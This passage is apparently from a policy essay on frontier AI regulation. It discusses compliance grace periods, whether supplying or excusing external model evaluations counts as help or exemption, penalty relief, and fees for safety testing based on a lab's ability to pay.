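Frontier developers need a grace period less than most companies do, because they know about their models well in advance. Ten thousand chips running at 40 percent utilization take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and a lab could write its framework and recruit testers in that time. But if the duties depend on revenue, a lab may have finished training long before they apply to it. The five testers in The Future Society's estimate would need more than five months, so a 90-day grace period would be too short for a lab that had prepared nothing. Legislators could allow extra time for the full evaluation while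 requiring incident reports and basic security from the first day.

### When help becomes an exemption

Some of these tools shift the safety work to someone else, while others leave it undone. If government specialists test a startup's model, the public gets the same protection as if the startup had paid for the test. But excusing a startup from outside evaluation because it can't find an evaluator removes that protection, even if the rule isn't called an exemption. Europe's code would protect the public better if the AI Office had to supply an evaluator whenever a developer couldn't find one.

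Relief from penalties is harder to classify as help or exemption. A sandbox participant avoids fines only while officials supervise it and can stop the tests, so it gives up some freedom in return. A pre-revenue lab with a maximum fine of zero makes no such trade, and is much like a small frontier developer in California, which has legal duties but mostly faces no civil penalty for ignoring them.

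Help can also be too generous. Kaplow argues that compliance costs discourage harmful activity, and a subsidy removes some of that discouragement. In the earlier example, a lab would close rather than pay $2 million for the full duties. If the government paid, the lab would stay open, and society would spend $2 million and bear $1 million in harm to gain $1.5 million in benefits.

Charging by ability to pay would avoid much of this waste. A university group could have its model tested for free, while Safe Superintelligence would pay full price for the same test and access to classified expertise. The fee could depend on the money a lab has raised as well as its sales. If the government set the fee wrong, it would lose some income, but a dangerous model would still be tested.
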